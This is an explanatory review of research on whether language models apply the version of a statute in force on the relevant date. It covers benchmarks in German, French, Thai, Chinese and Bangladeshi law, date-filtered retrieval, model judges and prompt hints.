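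A machine can keep up with the number of publications. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 1,031 acts passed by Thailand's Parliament since 2002, of which 567, about two a month, amended or repealed earlier law. Decrees and ministerial regulations add about six a week. Keeping every version is also practical, since the same team's database holds 394,943 dated versions of 106,041 sections of Thai law.

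Someone still has to work out what each publication affects. A search of titles for "hemp" would have missed both the new definition and its postponement, because Congress put them in acts on other subjects. Monitoring only the Controlled Substances Act would have turned up no amendment.

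## German statutes amended after training

Even if someone spots an amendment the day it is published, the model people consult still has to apply it. Prior and colleagues tested how well models do this with German federal statutes. They compared answers based on the model's weights alone with answers that also used either a web search or a store of every version of a statute and its in-force dates.

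### The questions

Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes, so the texts and dates came from buzer.de, a private website. The test covers six statutes, including the Civil Code, the Income Tax Act and the Code of Criminal Procedure.

A model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote the questions. For those about recent law, a program picked a section at random that had changed after November 1, 2024, and gave the model the text before and after. If the model found that the change affected something of substance, such as a right, a deadline or an amount, it wrote a short case set after the change. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer then checked all 697 questions and kept 312. They rejected the others because, for example, the amendment had changed only the wording, the model's answer contained a legal error, or the outcome was the same under both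 versions. The 312 are of three types:

- 115 questions about a rule that changed after November 1, 2024, where the new version governs;
- 113 questions where an older version governs, such as the one about the blood sample of March 2017;
- 84 questions that need several sections of a statute, at least one of them in an older version.

In the tenancy case, one of the 115, a landlord gives notice on February 10, 2025. The tenant cannot find another home and objects by email on February 20, and the landlord replies that only a signed letter counts. Section 574b of the Civil Code has required only text form since January 1, so the email is valid. A model that learned the old "written form" requirement will say it is invalid.

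One of the 84 questions concerns an auditor who negligently approved faulty accounts in March 2020, which cost the company €1.2 million. At the time, the Commercial Code capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap for such companies is now €1.5 million, so under current law the company would recover the full €1.2 million. A full answer also needs the sections on what an auditor must examine and certify.

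ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were used for the questions about recent law because their training text ended before the changes. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered the other questions. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them. A newer model's training text may well include the 2025 tenancy rule, but it will not include amendments made after its own cutoff.

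### From the question to the version in force

The retrieval system works in five steps:

1. A pattern-matching rule extracts the date of the facts from the question. In the tenancy case, this is a date in February 2025.
2. The model names the statute that applies, here the Civil Code.
3. The date filter removes every version that was not in force on that date, including the old section 574b.
4. The system selects sections from what remains. One variant turns the question into a vector and finds the six passages whose vectors are closest to it. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and asks it to choose.
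5. The model receives the full text of the selected sections and writes its answer.

The filter runs before the selection because the two versions of section 574b differ by only a few words. Their vectors are almost the same, so a similarity search could return either one.

In the web setting, the OpenAI and Anthropic models used their own search tools, which run only when the model calls them. DeepSeek V3.2 had no such tool, so a separate program ran a Google search and pasted the snippets into the prompt.

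### Results for recent amendments

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it relied on and the version of the statute it applied. The table shows the share of the 115 answers that received full marks and the number of refusals.

| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, weights alone | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
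| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, date filter and embeddings | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, date filter and table of contents | 83% | 46% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, weights alone | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and embeddings | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and table of contents | 83% | 50% | 71% | 2 |

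Retrieval with the date filter clearly beat both alternatives, and the two ways of selecting sections performed about equally well. Web search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 much more than ChatGPT-5.1. One possible reason is that ChatGPT-5.1 searched less often, since a model may not run a search when it has high confidence in an old rule.

The filter should leave only the right version of the statute in the store, yet at least a quarter of the answers did not get full marks for the version. The rule may have extracted the wrong date, the search may have missed the section, or the model may have answered from what it learned in training despite the text in the prompt. The published scores do not separate these causes.

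### A correct outcome without correct reasoning

Using only its weights, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome in 46 of 115 cases, but none of its answers had fully correct reasoning. Many questions have only two possible outcomes, such as valid or invalid, so guessing would get about half of those right. A model that always applied the old law would get almost none right, because the reviewers rejected questions with the same outcome under both versions. The 40 percent score could therefore come from a mix of old rules and guesses, so it doesn't mean that the model had learned 40 percent of the amendments.

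In the tenancy case, for instance, an answer might reach the correct outcome by calling the email valid, but only because the landlord had replied to it, which has nothing to do with section 574b. Only 16 of ChatGPT-5.1's answers earned full marks for the version of the statute, so at least 30 of its 46 correct outcomes came from answers without full marks for the version. A test that checked only the outcome would have counted all 46 as successes.

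The zero means that no answer earned full marks for reasoning, but the average reasoning score was about 0.2. The standard was hard to meet, since only about half of the answers met it even with the right text in the prompt.

Prior and colleagues interpret the few refusals as a sign that models give outdated law with confidence. That is probably true of ChatGPT-5.1, which never refused. But the prompt told the models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to return a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. In the weights-only setting, the models received no texts, so a model that followed the prompt literally would have refused every question. Claude Sonnet 3.7's 22 refusals may reflect how it interpreted the instruction as much as any uncertainty about the law.

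### Older law and web search

On the 113 questions about a single older provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the correct outcome 35 percent of the time from its weights, 64 percent with web search and about 80 percent with filtered retrieval. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 50 percent from its weights, 47 percent with web search and 73 percent with filtered retrieval. DeepSeek V3.2 gained least from retrieval, rising from 37 percent to between 44 and 50 percent, and scored 40 percent with web search.

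Web search did worse on questions about older facts. When Prior and colleagues split the questions at October 2014, answers based on web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the more recent half. In the other settings the difference was only about 0.05 and not statistically significant. Much of the recency bias in this test therefore came from the search, and there is only weak evidence that the models themselves are biased towards newer law. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and so return current law even when the question is about 2009. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

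Questions that needed several provisions were somewhat harder. The only significant drop in outcome scores was for ChatGPT-5.2 with embedding search, from 0.73 to 0.60, and refusals account for much of it. The model refused 20 of the 84 multi-provision questions and 11 of the 113 simpler ones. Assuming refusals scored zero, it reached the correct outcome on about 80 percent of the simpler questions it answered and 75 percent of the harder ones. Six passages may often be too few when a case depends on four or five sections, and in those cases refusing was the right response.

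### Weak points in the design

The questions state their dates, which makes the first retrieval step much easier than it would be in practice. A real tenant might write "my landlord gave me notice last month", and a pattern-matching rule would find no date. Questions with several dates can be just as hard to handle. If a landlord gives notice on December 20, 2024 and the tenant objects by email on January 10, 2025, the email would also be valid under the reference answer to the tenancy case, which relies on the version of the statute in force when the tenant objected. A rule that took the first date in the question would retrieve the old version and lead to the opposite answer. In some disputes, such as those over contracts that predate China's Civil Code, the choice of date is itself a legal question.

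A model also wrote the questions. The reviewers rejected more than half of them, which suggests that the check was both serious and necessary. The remaining questions are tidy cases that each depend on an amendment, and 39 of them share an amendment with another question. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model errs on the questions that lawyers ordinarily ask.

The grading looks more reliable. A legal expert independently scored 192 answers, and chance-corrected agreement with the model judge was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower on whether an answer relied on the right provisions (0.55), and lower for answers without retrieval than for answers with it. Grading errors of this size could explain a gap of 3 or 4 points between settings, but not a gap of 40.

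Another objection to the judge comes from Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), whose *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* studies French tax law. They argue that a model judge shares the bias it is supposed to detect, and may accept an outdated figure because it matches the judge's own memory. That would be a serious problem for a judge working from memory, but Prior and colleagues' judge had a reference answer to compare with. Its agreement with the expert was highest on the questions about recent amendments, where this bias should do the most harm.

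The largest gap is that Prior and colleagues give no figures for the date filter's effect. They report only that accuracy dropped substantially when they switched it off for some of the questions, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the filter and how much from simply giving the models statutes to read.

### What the date filter contributes

Cymbler and colleagues do give figures for a similar comparison. Their store holds 32,436 versions of articles from the French tax codes, and each of their 209 questions asks for a number that applied on a particular date. To illustrate the problem they use article 219, under which the standard rate of corporate tax was 33⅓ percent in 2018 and has been 25 percent since 2022. A simple program checked whether each answer contained the right article and the right number. The averages for eleven models were:

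| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% |
| The current text of the right article | 2.7% |
| Up to five articles found by search, each in the version in force on the date | 98.3% |
| The right article in the version in force on the date | 99.1% |

The two low figures largely reflect how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions, as they acknowledge. They kept only questions that none of the models had answered correctly in four attempts, and dropped those whose answer still appeared in the current text, so the figures don't show that 97 percent of answers about French tax are wrong. The high figures are more informative, because they show that models can easily pick the right version of a law once the store holds every version with its dates. Even the weakest of the eleven models reached 95 percent. The questions made the task easier, since 175 of the 209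 name the article, and the models only had to copy a number. The German questions ask for a legal argument, which is probably why the scores there are lower.

The loss is much smaller for questions not selected in this way. In the Thai test described earlier, which takes its questions from court decisions, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that models scored an average of 0.25 points out of 10 lower when they read the current text of an amended section. They scored 0.79 points lower when the provision had since been repealed, which left nothing in current law to cite. When models had to search for the law themselves, searching the versions in force on the relevant date recovered part of the loss, but only for models that used the search tool.

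Few tests would reveal such losses. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks and concluded that none grades a model on which version of the law it uses, although one of the 53, by Prior and colleagues, does. Benchmarks also go out of date. An earlier one by Akarajaradwong's group, which is Thai, used the statutes of 2024, and two years later 2.3 percent of its citations no longer matched the current text.

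A dated store of statutes is harder to build for some countries than for others. France publishes the full version history of its tax articles through an official interface. For *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese law, law students searched three laws for provisions that had changed significantly. The resulting collection covers 13 amended versions from 2000 to 2025 and gives the dates between which each provision was in force.

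### Replaced documents in the store

If a store lacks these dates, or has a wrong one, the model can receive a document that has since been replaced. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how such documents affect models' answers in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance or law, 100 of them legal. A typical legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that had required courts to defer to federal agencies. They took the questions each model answered correctly without any documents and asked them again with one outdated document in the prompt.

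The outdated document overturned 30 percent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of a Qwen model's, although the prompt contained no instruction to trust it. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. These four percentages are rough because they come from only about 50 questions per model. Across four models and four subjects, the share of correct answers overturned under such an instruction ranged from 17 to 91 percent. GPT-5.5, a more capable model, was no safer and lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

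Up-to-date documents had the opposite effect, since the models followed them in 97 to 100 percent of trials. But models mostly follow whatever document they receive. An instruction like Prior and colleagues', to answer solely from the texts provided, makes sense when a date filter has already removed superseded versions. Without the filter, it would probably make the damage worse.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates in the prompt help. They took 50 documents with a known last day of validity and asked about each one twice, once for a date when it still applied and once for a later date. Changing only the date made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also gave the date the document stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.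 For the old section 574b, a label such as "in force until December 31, 2024" should therefore work much better than the year of the text, and such labels are easy to add if the store has the dates. However, the test questions had two answer options, which makes them easier than open legal advice.

### Ranking by period of validity

A system can also keep every version and rank the valid ones higher, instead of removing versions with a date filter. Ahmed and colleagues tried a simple form of this ranking that favours recent documents. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It had little effect without dates, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

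Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, rank by the period in which a clause is valid. An ordinary search first collects candidates, and the system then scores each one:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × exp(−γz)

Here z measures how far the date in the question lies outside the clause's period of validity. It is 0 for a date inside the period and about 1 for the candidate furthest from the date. The constant γ sets how sharply the score falls with distance, and α sets how much the date counts relative to the wording.

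Suppose the candidates for the tenant's email of February 20, 2025 are the two versions of section 574b, with similarities of 0.90 for the old one and 0.88 for the new one. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and leave out the formula's secondary terms. The old version ended 51 days before the email. Because it is further from the email's date than the new version, it gets z = 1 and a score of 0.45 + 0.18 = 0.63. The new version, which is the correct one, gets 0.44 + 0.50 = 0.94.

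If we add a third candidate that expired 20 years before the email, it becomes the furthest off, and z for the old section 574b shrinks to 51 divided by 7,300, or 0.007. The old section's score rises to 0.45 + 0.497 = 0.947, just above the new version's 0.94, and the tenant gets the wrong answer. A larger γ would prevent this, but a score that treats a near miss as almost valid will always have difficulty with an amendment that took effect a few weeks before the event, while a hard filter will not.

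The softer method has an advantage when older cases are exempt from a new rule. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, a university changes its graduation rules but lets students who enrolled before 2021 keep the old ones. If one of those students asks today whether they need to write a thesis, a filter set to today's date could remove the old rule that still applies to them.

Nam and colleagues report that their method improved the ranking of the first ten results by up to 28.6 percent, depending on the search method. They measured this with nDCG, which gives more credit for placing the right documents near the top. A model wrote both the 12,000 Korean questions and the regulations they refer to, and the regulations have neat amendment histories with a date for each version. Real regulations are messier, so the gain in practice may well be smaller.

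### Model judges and gaps in the record

A developer can also have a second model, called a judge, check each answer for outdated sources before the user sees it. The judge often receives a record of which document replaced which. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when this record has gaps. They used 48 replacements among internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps an exact index. In each case the judge received an answer that cited the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents.

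With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A few lines of ordinary code that looked up the record would have caught all 48. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
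|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did better without the record than with the incomplete one, and they usually passed the outdated citation without comment. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true but did nearly as much harm. When warned that the record had gaps, three judges did about as well as they had without the record, but the warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5, for example, wrongly called 8 of 48 valid standards replaced when it had only the texts, none with the record, and 8 again with the record and the warning.

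These results suggest separating the two checks, with code looking up the record and the judge given only the texts. For GPT-5.5, this combination would have caught 47 of the 48 outdated citations but also raised the 8 false alarms. Shah and colleagues did not test the combination as a system.

Statutes are probably harder to judge than these standards. A new internet standard usually replaces the whole old one and often repeats its title and abstract, and the judges were better at spotting replacements that resembled the original. An amendment to a statute may change two words in one section and leave the rest in force. Shah and colleagues first tried their method on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, using a record and an answer key that AI tools had drafted. Human reviewers disagreed with the key in 18 of 60 cases, so the team described the results but drew no conclusions from them.

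### Whether small models use the law they receive

A model may ignore or misread the right version of a statute even when it is in the prompt. This matters most for small models, which cost less to run and are therefore attractive where lawyers are scarce. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Bangladesh using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Without the law in the prompt, the models repeatedly cited India's 1973 Code of Criminal Procedure instead of Bangladesh's 1898 code. The likely cause is similar to that of outdated answers, since the training text probably contains far more about the Indian code.

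The team gave the models questions from the Bangladeshi bar exams, with and without sections of law that a search had found. A question counted only if the model got it right in three separate runs. On the English version of the 2022 exam, adding the law lowered the smallest model's score from 7 out of 100 to 2 and raised the largest model's from 32 to 46. Further training on 2,165 questions with the relevant law in the prompt raised the smallest model's score with retrieved law from 2 to 34, but the largest model showed no clear gain overall.

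The exam's answer key doesn't list the section that governs each question. When a model got a question wrong, the search might have missed the section, or the model might have received it and not used it. A follow-up under the same main title, also by Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), removed this doubt by supplying the governing section with each of 150 new questions, along with four other sections from the same act. The model had to choose the right answer four times, with the options rotated so that each appeared once in every position.

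Five of the six small models gained between 14.7 and 19.3 percentage points when given the text of the law, and the best of them rose from 77 to 94 percent. The sixth, the smallest Llama model at 1 billion parameters, gained nothing. When the team replaced the governing section with another from the same act, the five models that had improved lost between 8.0 and 15.3 points, so most of the benefit came from the governing section and not from legal text in general.

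Further training raised some scores but did not detectably increase how much the models relied on the governing section. It taught them the answer format, which can be mistaken for legal skill. On the same set of exam answers, one model gained 50 points when a program accepted only the exact format, but 3 points when the team read the model's preferred option directly from its probabilities. The earlier study used a more forgiving scoring rule, but its large gains may still be partly due to format.

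None of this tests an amendment directly. The questions come from long-standing acts and, unlike the German questions, were not chosen to contradict what the models remember. But the same control would work for the German questions. If Prior and colleagues' models received the governing section every time, any remaining errors about the version would have to come from the models, not the search.

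## China's Civil Code and cases still governed by the old law

Each German question states its dates and depends on an amendment chosen in advance. Real disputes often involve several dates, and a court has to decide which one determines the applicable law. Chinese courts have often had to do this since the Civil Code took effect in 2021. Huang and colleagues used the courts' judgments to test whether models can do it too.

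### One code in place of nine statutes

China's legislature adopted the Civil Code on May 28, 2020, and it took effect on January 1, 2021. Nine laws ceased to apply that day, including the Contract Law, the Marriage Law, the Inheritance Law and the Guarantee Law, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. Many of the old rules survive in the Code under a new name and article number, while others changed in substance. China Daily reported that the country's top court began checking 591 existing judicial interpretations against the Code.

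Courts still apply the repealed laws to older events. Someone who lent money in 2017 may not sue until 2021, and an appeal can push the final judgment into 2023. The rules for choosing between old and new law are in the Supreme People's Court's *Einige Bestimmungen des Obersten Volksgerichts zur zeitlichen Wirkung* (2020), a Chinese text with a German translation. The starting point is the law in force when the relevant facts occurred. If the facts began before 2021 and continued afterwards, the Code normally applies. Three general rules modify this:

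- A court applies the Code to older facts if doing so better protects people's lawful rights, social and economic order, and "core socialist values".
- If the old law had no rule on a point and the Code has one, a court may use the Code's rule, unless that would clearly reduce someone's rights, add to their duties or defeat their reasonable expectations.
- If the old law had only a general principle and the Code has a specific rule, the old law governs, but the court may draw on the Code in its reasoning.

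The first of these is so broad that two careful judges could disagree about the same case. For some common disputes, the court laid down more definite rules:

| Situation | Old law applies if | The Code applies if |
|---|---|---|
| Parties dispute the performance of a contract from before 2021 | The performance in dispute took place before 2021 | It took place later |
| A wrongful act before 2021 caused harm | The harm also appeared before 2021 | The harm appeared later |
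| A tenant claims the Code's priority right to rent the home again | The lease ended before 2021 | The lease ended later |
| A contract from before 2021 is void under the old law but valid under the Code | Never | Always |
| A court reopens a case that had ended before 2021 | Always | Never |

### One inheritance under both versions

Suppose a woman died in 2019 without a will, and her closest relatives were a sister and the daughter of a brother who had died before her. Under article 11 of the old Inheritance Law, only the descendants of a dead child could take their parent's place as heirs, so the sister would receive everything. Article 1128 of the Code extends this right to the children of a dead brother or sister, so the niece would receive half. Because the woman died in 2019, a court deciding the case in 2023 should apply the old law.

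If there is no sister, nobody inherits under the old law. The Supreme People's Court made an exception for this situation, so the niece can inherit under the Code unless the estate was fully settled before 2021. The date of death alone therefore doesn't determine which law applies.

Under article 12 of the old Guarantee Law, courts presumed that people who guaranteed the same debt without agreeing on shares were jointly liable. *Liability for Joint Suretyship in the Absence of Agreement on Suretyship Shares* (Wang, 2026) explains that article 699 of the Code changed that presumption. Lawyers still argue over the effects of the change. If two friends gave the 2016 guarantee in Huang and colleagues' example, the court will probably start from the old presumption.

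### How TALD-Bench scores an answer

The test, called TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. In half of them the court applied the old statutes, and in the other half the Code. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and has to name the provisions that apply. The provisions that the court cited serve as the answer key. The score for a case is

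score = (provisions that model and court both name, in the same version) / (provisions that either of them names)

Suppose a court decided a loan dispute under three old provisions, on repayment, interest and guarantors. A model cites the old provision on repayment, the Code's provision on guarantors and an irrelevant old provision on sales. The two lists contain five different provisions and share one, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2. If the model had cited the Code's versions of all three relevant provisions, it would have scored 0.

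The answer key records what a court did, but other answers are sometimes defensible. If a judge could have applied the Code to older facts and chose not to, a model that cites the Code scores 0 even if another judge would have applied it. The two halves are also equal in size by design, so the results don't show how often a lawyer would run into the problem.

Huang and colleagues drew 100 cases from each half because running every model on every judgment would have cost too much. They repeated this four times and gave all the models the same samples.

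### New law where old law governs

The table shows the average scores of nine models, each in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

| Model | Cases under the Code | Cases under old law |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 |
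| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 |

The standard errors are all below 0.03, so gaps this large can't be due to sampling error. The high scores on cases under the Code show that the models are good at finding relevant provisions. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to what a program would score if it found the right provisions and always cited them from the Code. LegalOne-8B, which had special training on legal data, did no better on old law than several general models.

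Huang and colleagues also sorted the errors, weighting them so that a case with many provisions counted no more than a case with one. The errors show a clear recency bias. Depending on the model, 69 to 94 percent were citations of the Code where old law governed, and no more than 14 percent were citations of an old statute where the Code governed.

Newer models do better on old-law cases, but the gap remains. GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 0.410 on these cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 up to 0.323. When GPT-5.6 Luna went from no reasoning to high reasoning effort, its old-law score rose from 0.029 to 0.333, but its score on cases under the Code fell from 0.803 to 0.596. More reasoning led it to cite old law more often, including in some cases governed by the Code.

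### What the models know about the two versions

Huang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether the models had failed because they didn't know the old law or the rules for choosing between versions.

In one set of 50 questions, the models read the text of a provision and had to say whether it came from the Code or the earlier statute. All the provisions had changed in substance, and half the texts were the old versions. One question gave the old rule that only the descendants of a dead child can take their parent's place as heirs. The models got 88 to 100 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

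The other set had 16 questions about the Supreme People's Court's rules, each with two options. In a typical one, a contract made before the Code was still being performed afterwards, and the model had to choose which law governs a dispute about the later performance. Every model got more than 80 percent right, which means at least 13 questions. The test is coarse, but random guessing would produce a score that high only about once in a hundred attempts.

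Both sets test recognition, which is easier than recall. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of Chinese law, asked models to name the version of a law in force on a given date. The best of eight models scored 61 percent. In about 85 percent of the errors, the model named the right law but gave the wrong version label or left it out. Some of these may be mistakes about labels more than about the law. But verbatim recall also seems uneven. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* asked models to recite articles of criminal and procedural law, and they recited versions from 2021 and 2022 better than older or newer ones.

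Li and colleagues also found that models handle the dates in a case well. GPT-5.4 put events in the right order 98 percent of the time and counted the days between them equally well. But its accuracy in deciding whether a right had expired under a statutory time limit was 59 percent, or 69 percent with reasoning. This fits Huang and colleagues' diagnosis that models have much of the knowledge they need but have difficulty applying rules about time to a particular case.

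### A reminder about dates

If the knowledge is there, a reminder might be enough to bring it out. The standard prompt asked only which provisions should apply to the case. Huang and colleagues compared it with two alternatives:

- The weak hint told the model to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity. It didn't say how to choose between old and new law.
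- The strong hint added that civil law is generally not retroactive, that the timing might therefore require the old law, and that there are exceptions, which it summarised.

The scores below are for old-law cases only.

| Model and mode | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 0.082 | 0.444 | 0.456 |
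| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | 0.080 | 0.337 | 0.435 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.020 | 0.350 | 0.395 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |

The weak hint contains no law and no retrieved text, so the models that improved must have drawn on knowledge they already had. This is the study's best evidence that models have knowledge they don't use without a hint. It also suggests a simple remedy, since anyone who deploys a model can add such a sentence to the prompt. But even with a hint, the models scored well below their 0.70 to 0.84 on cases under the Code.

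A serious gap in the experiment is that Huang and colleagues tried the hints only on old-law cases, so the hints' effect on cases under the Code is unknown. A hint that made a model cite old statutes more often, whatever the facts, would produce the same gains in this table. The strong hint is particularly open to this objection because it explicitly mentions the old law. GPT-5.6 Luna's losses on cases under the Code show that the risk is real.

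The default prompt may also make the models look worse than they are, because it omits when the court is deciding the case and that an older law might matter. A model could take the question to be about current law, which is what most people who ask about the law want to know. If so, the hint clarifies the question as much as it improves the reasoning. The result is the same for users, though, since few people without legal training would think to add the hint.

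### General reasoning ability

Without a hint, models that did well on general reasoning tests had hardly any advantage on old-law cases. Huang and colleagues measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Without a hint, old-law scores had a correlation of 0.15 with GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 0.16 with Humanity's Last Exam (an academic test) and 0.19 with LiveCodeBench (a programming test). The weak hint raised these to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.70, and the strong hint to 0.46, 0.58 and 0.76. Huang and colleagues conclude that the preference for new law had kept the models that reason better from using their ability.

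The figures are uncertain because they come from only 13 combinations of model and mode (10 for LiveCodeBench), and several of these are the same model with reasoning on and off. With 13 pairs, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and both GPQA figures are below that.

The rise also seems to come mainly from the difference between modes, since the seven of 13 combinations that reason before answering made most of the gains. Among those seven, the correlation between GPQA and old-law scores is slightly negative under both hints (−0.14 with the weak one). The data therefore support the narrower conclusion that a hint helps a model that reasons before it answers, but they don't show that a better reasoner gains more from it.

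Reasoning without a hint did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.014 and 0.026 at every level of effort, and Qwen3-30B did much worse with reasoning than without. Its 0.292 without reasoning was the best unhinted score in the main experiments, ahead of far stronger models. Huang and colleagues don't give its score without reasoning on cases under the Code, so it may just cite old statutes more often regardless of which law applies.

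### Uncertainty while choosing a version

Huang and colleagues also looked for signs of what the hints change inside the reasoning. Their measure was entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens (words or parts of words):

H = −Σ p × log(p)

H is about 0.33 when a model gives one continuation a probability of 0.90 and another 0.10, and about 0.46 when the probabilities are 0.83 and 0.17. The team ran four models on their own machines and averaged H over the points in the reasoning where the model named a law or discussed whether a law was in force.

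| Model | Entropy without hint | Entropy with strong hint | Score without hint | Score with strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.238 | 0.266 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
| Qwen3-80B | 1.148 | 1.211 | 0.050 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.315 | 0.462 | 0.020 | 0.450 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.147 | 0.173 | 0.093 | 0.298 |

With the hints, all four models were less certain at these points and more often right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models normally settle on the Code too quickly and that a hint makes them consider the alternatives. A simpler explanation also fits the numbers. A prompt that mentions retroactivity makes words about older law more likely, which spreads the probabilities whether or not the model weighs the alternatives. For Qwen3-235B, going from the weak hint to the strong one raised entropy from 0.253 to 0.266 but left the score unchanged. Huang and colleagues acknowledge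 that they did not change the uncertainty directly, which would be necessary to find out whether it causes the improvement. They also leave open whether training produced the preference for new law.

### An agent that searches by date

Another remedy is to train a model to look up the right version. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* describes LegalSearch-R1, a search agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The agent can search the web, read pages and query a database of all historical versions of 16 Chinese laws, which can be filtered by date. When the agent queries the database for "2004 notarized will", another model extracts the date for the filter.

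The agent was trained by reinforcement learning on 3,584 questions. It tried each question eight times, earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then made the choices in the more successful attempts more likely. The agent was not instructed to include dates in its searches, but it did so increasingly often. In the main test, it ran 502 searches with a date, while the other search agents ran between 97 and 227.

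LegalSearch-R1 scored 97 out of 100 for overlap with the official text when asked to recite an article as it stood at a given time. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, scored 63 from memory, and the best of the other search agents scored 54. Much of this lead probably comes from the store, since an agent with the official text only needs to copy it. On case-analysis questions, LegalSearch-R1 scored 46 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 50 percent. Few of those questions mention a year, so they barely test whether a model chooses the right version of a law, but the results do show that better retrieval doesn't guarantee better legal analysis.

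In one published example, a couple made a handwritten will in 2001, a notarised one in 2002 and an audio recording in 2004, the year they both died. Under article 20 of the old Inheritance Law, a later will in another form could not override a notarised one, whereas under article 1142 of the Code, the last will counts. The agent correctly chose the notarised will. According to its search record, however, the store returned both articles, so the agent made the final choice through its own reasoning rather than the filter.

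### Which event sets the date

In that example, everything happened long before 2021. Suppose instead that a father has a will notarised in 2019, writes a new one by hand in 2022 and dies in 2023. A filter set to 2019 would return the old law, under which the notarised will stands. A filter set to 2022 or 2023 would return the Code, under which the handwritten will replaces it. The filter returns the correct law for whichever date it is given, but it can't determine which date to use. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, the Code applies because he made the new will after the Code took effect.

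LegalSearch-R1's store holds only statutes, and these rules are a judicial interpretation, so the agent would have to find them on the web. Its tests seldom required that search. About two thirds of the questions mention a specific year, and the task treats the relevant date as part of the question. Huang and colleagues make the same point about date-filtered search in general, so their test leaves the choice of date to the model.

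The case of the childless woman's niece is harder for a filter. The obvious date to use is the woman's death in 2019, which selects the old law, under which the niece inherits nothing. That answer is wrong if the estate was still open in 2021. A system could instead retrieve both versions and the transitional rules and let the model choose, in effect combining the dated store with the strong hint. Neither team measured how well that would work.

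### Why the German evidence looks weaker

Prior and colleagues call their evidence of recency bias mixed, because only answers based on web search did significantly better on recent questions. Their results differ from the Chinese ones partly because the two teams compared different things. In every question that Prior and colleagues used for this comparison, including the recent ones, an older version of the law applied at least in part. A model that always applied today's law would therefore do equally badly on older and recent questions, and the comparison would show no bias. Huang and colleagues compared cases under old law with cases under new law, which would reveal the bias of such a model.

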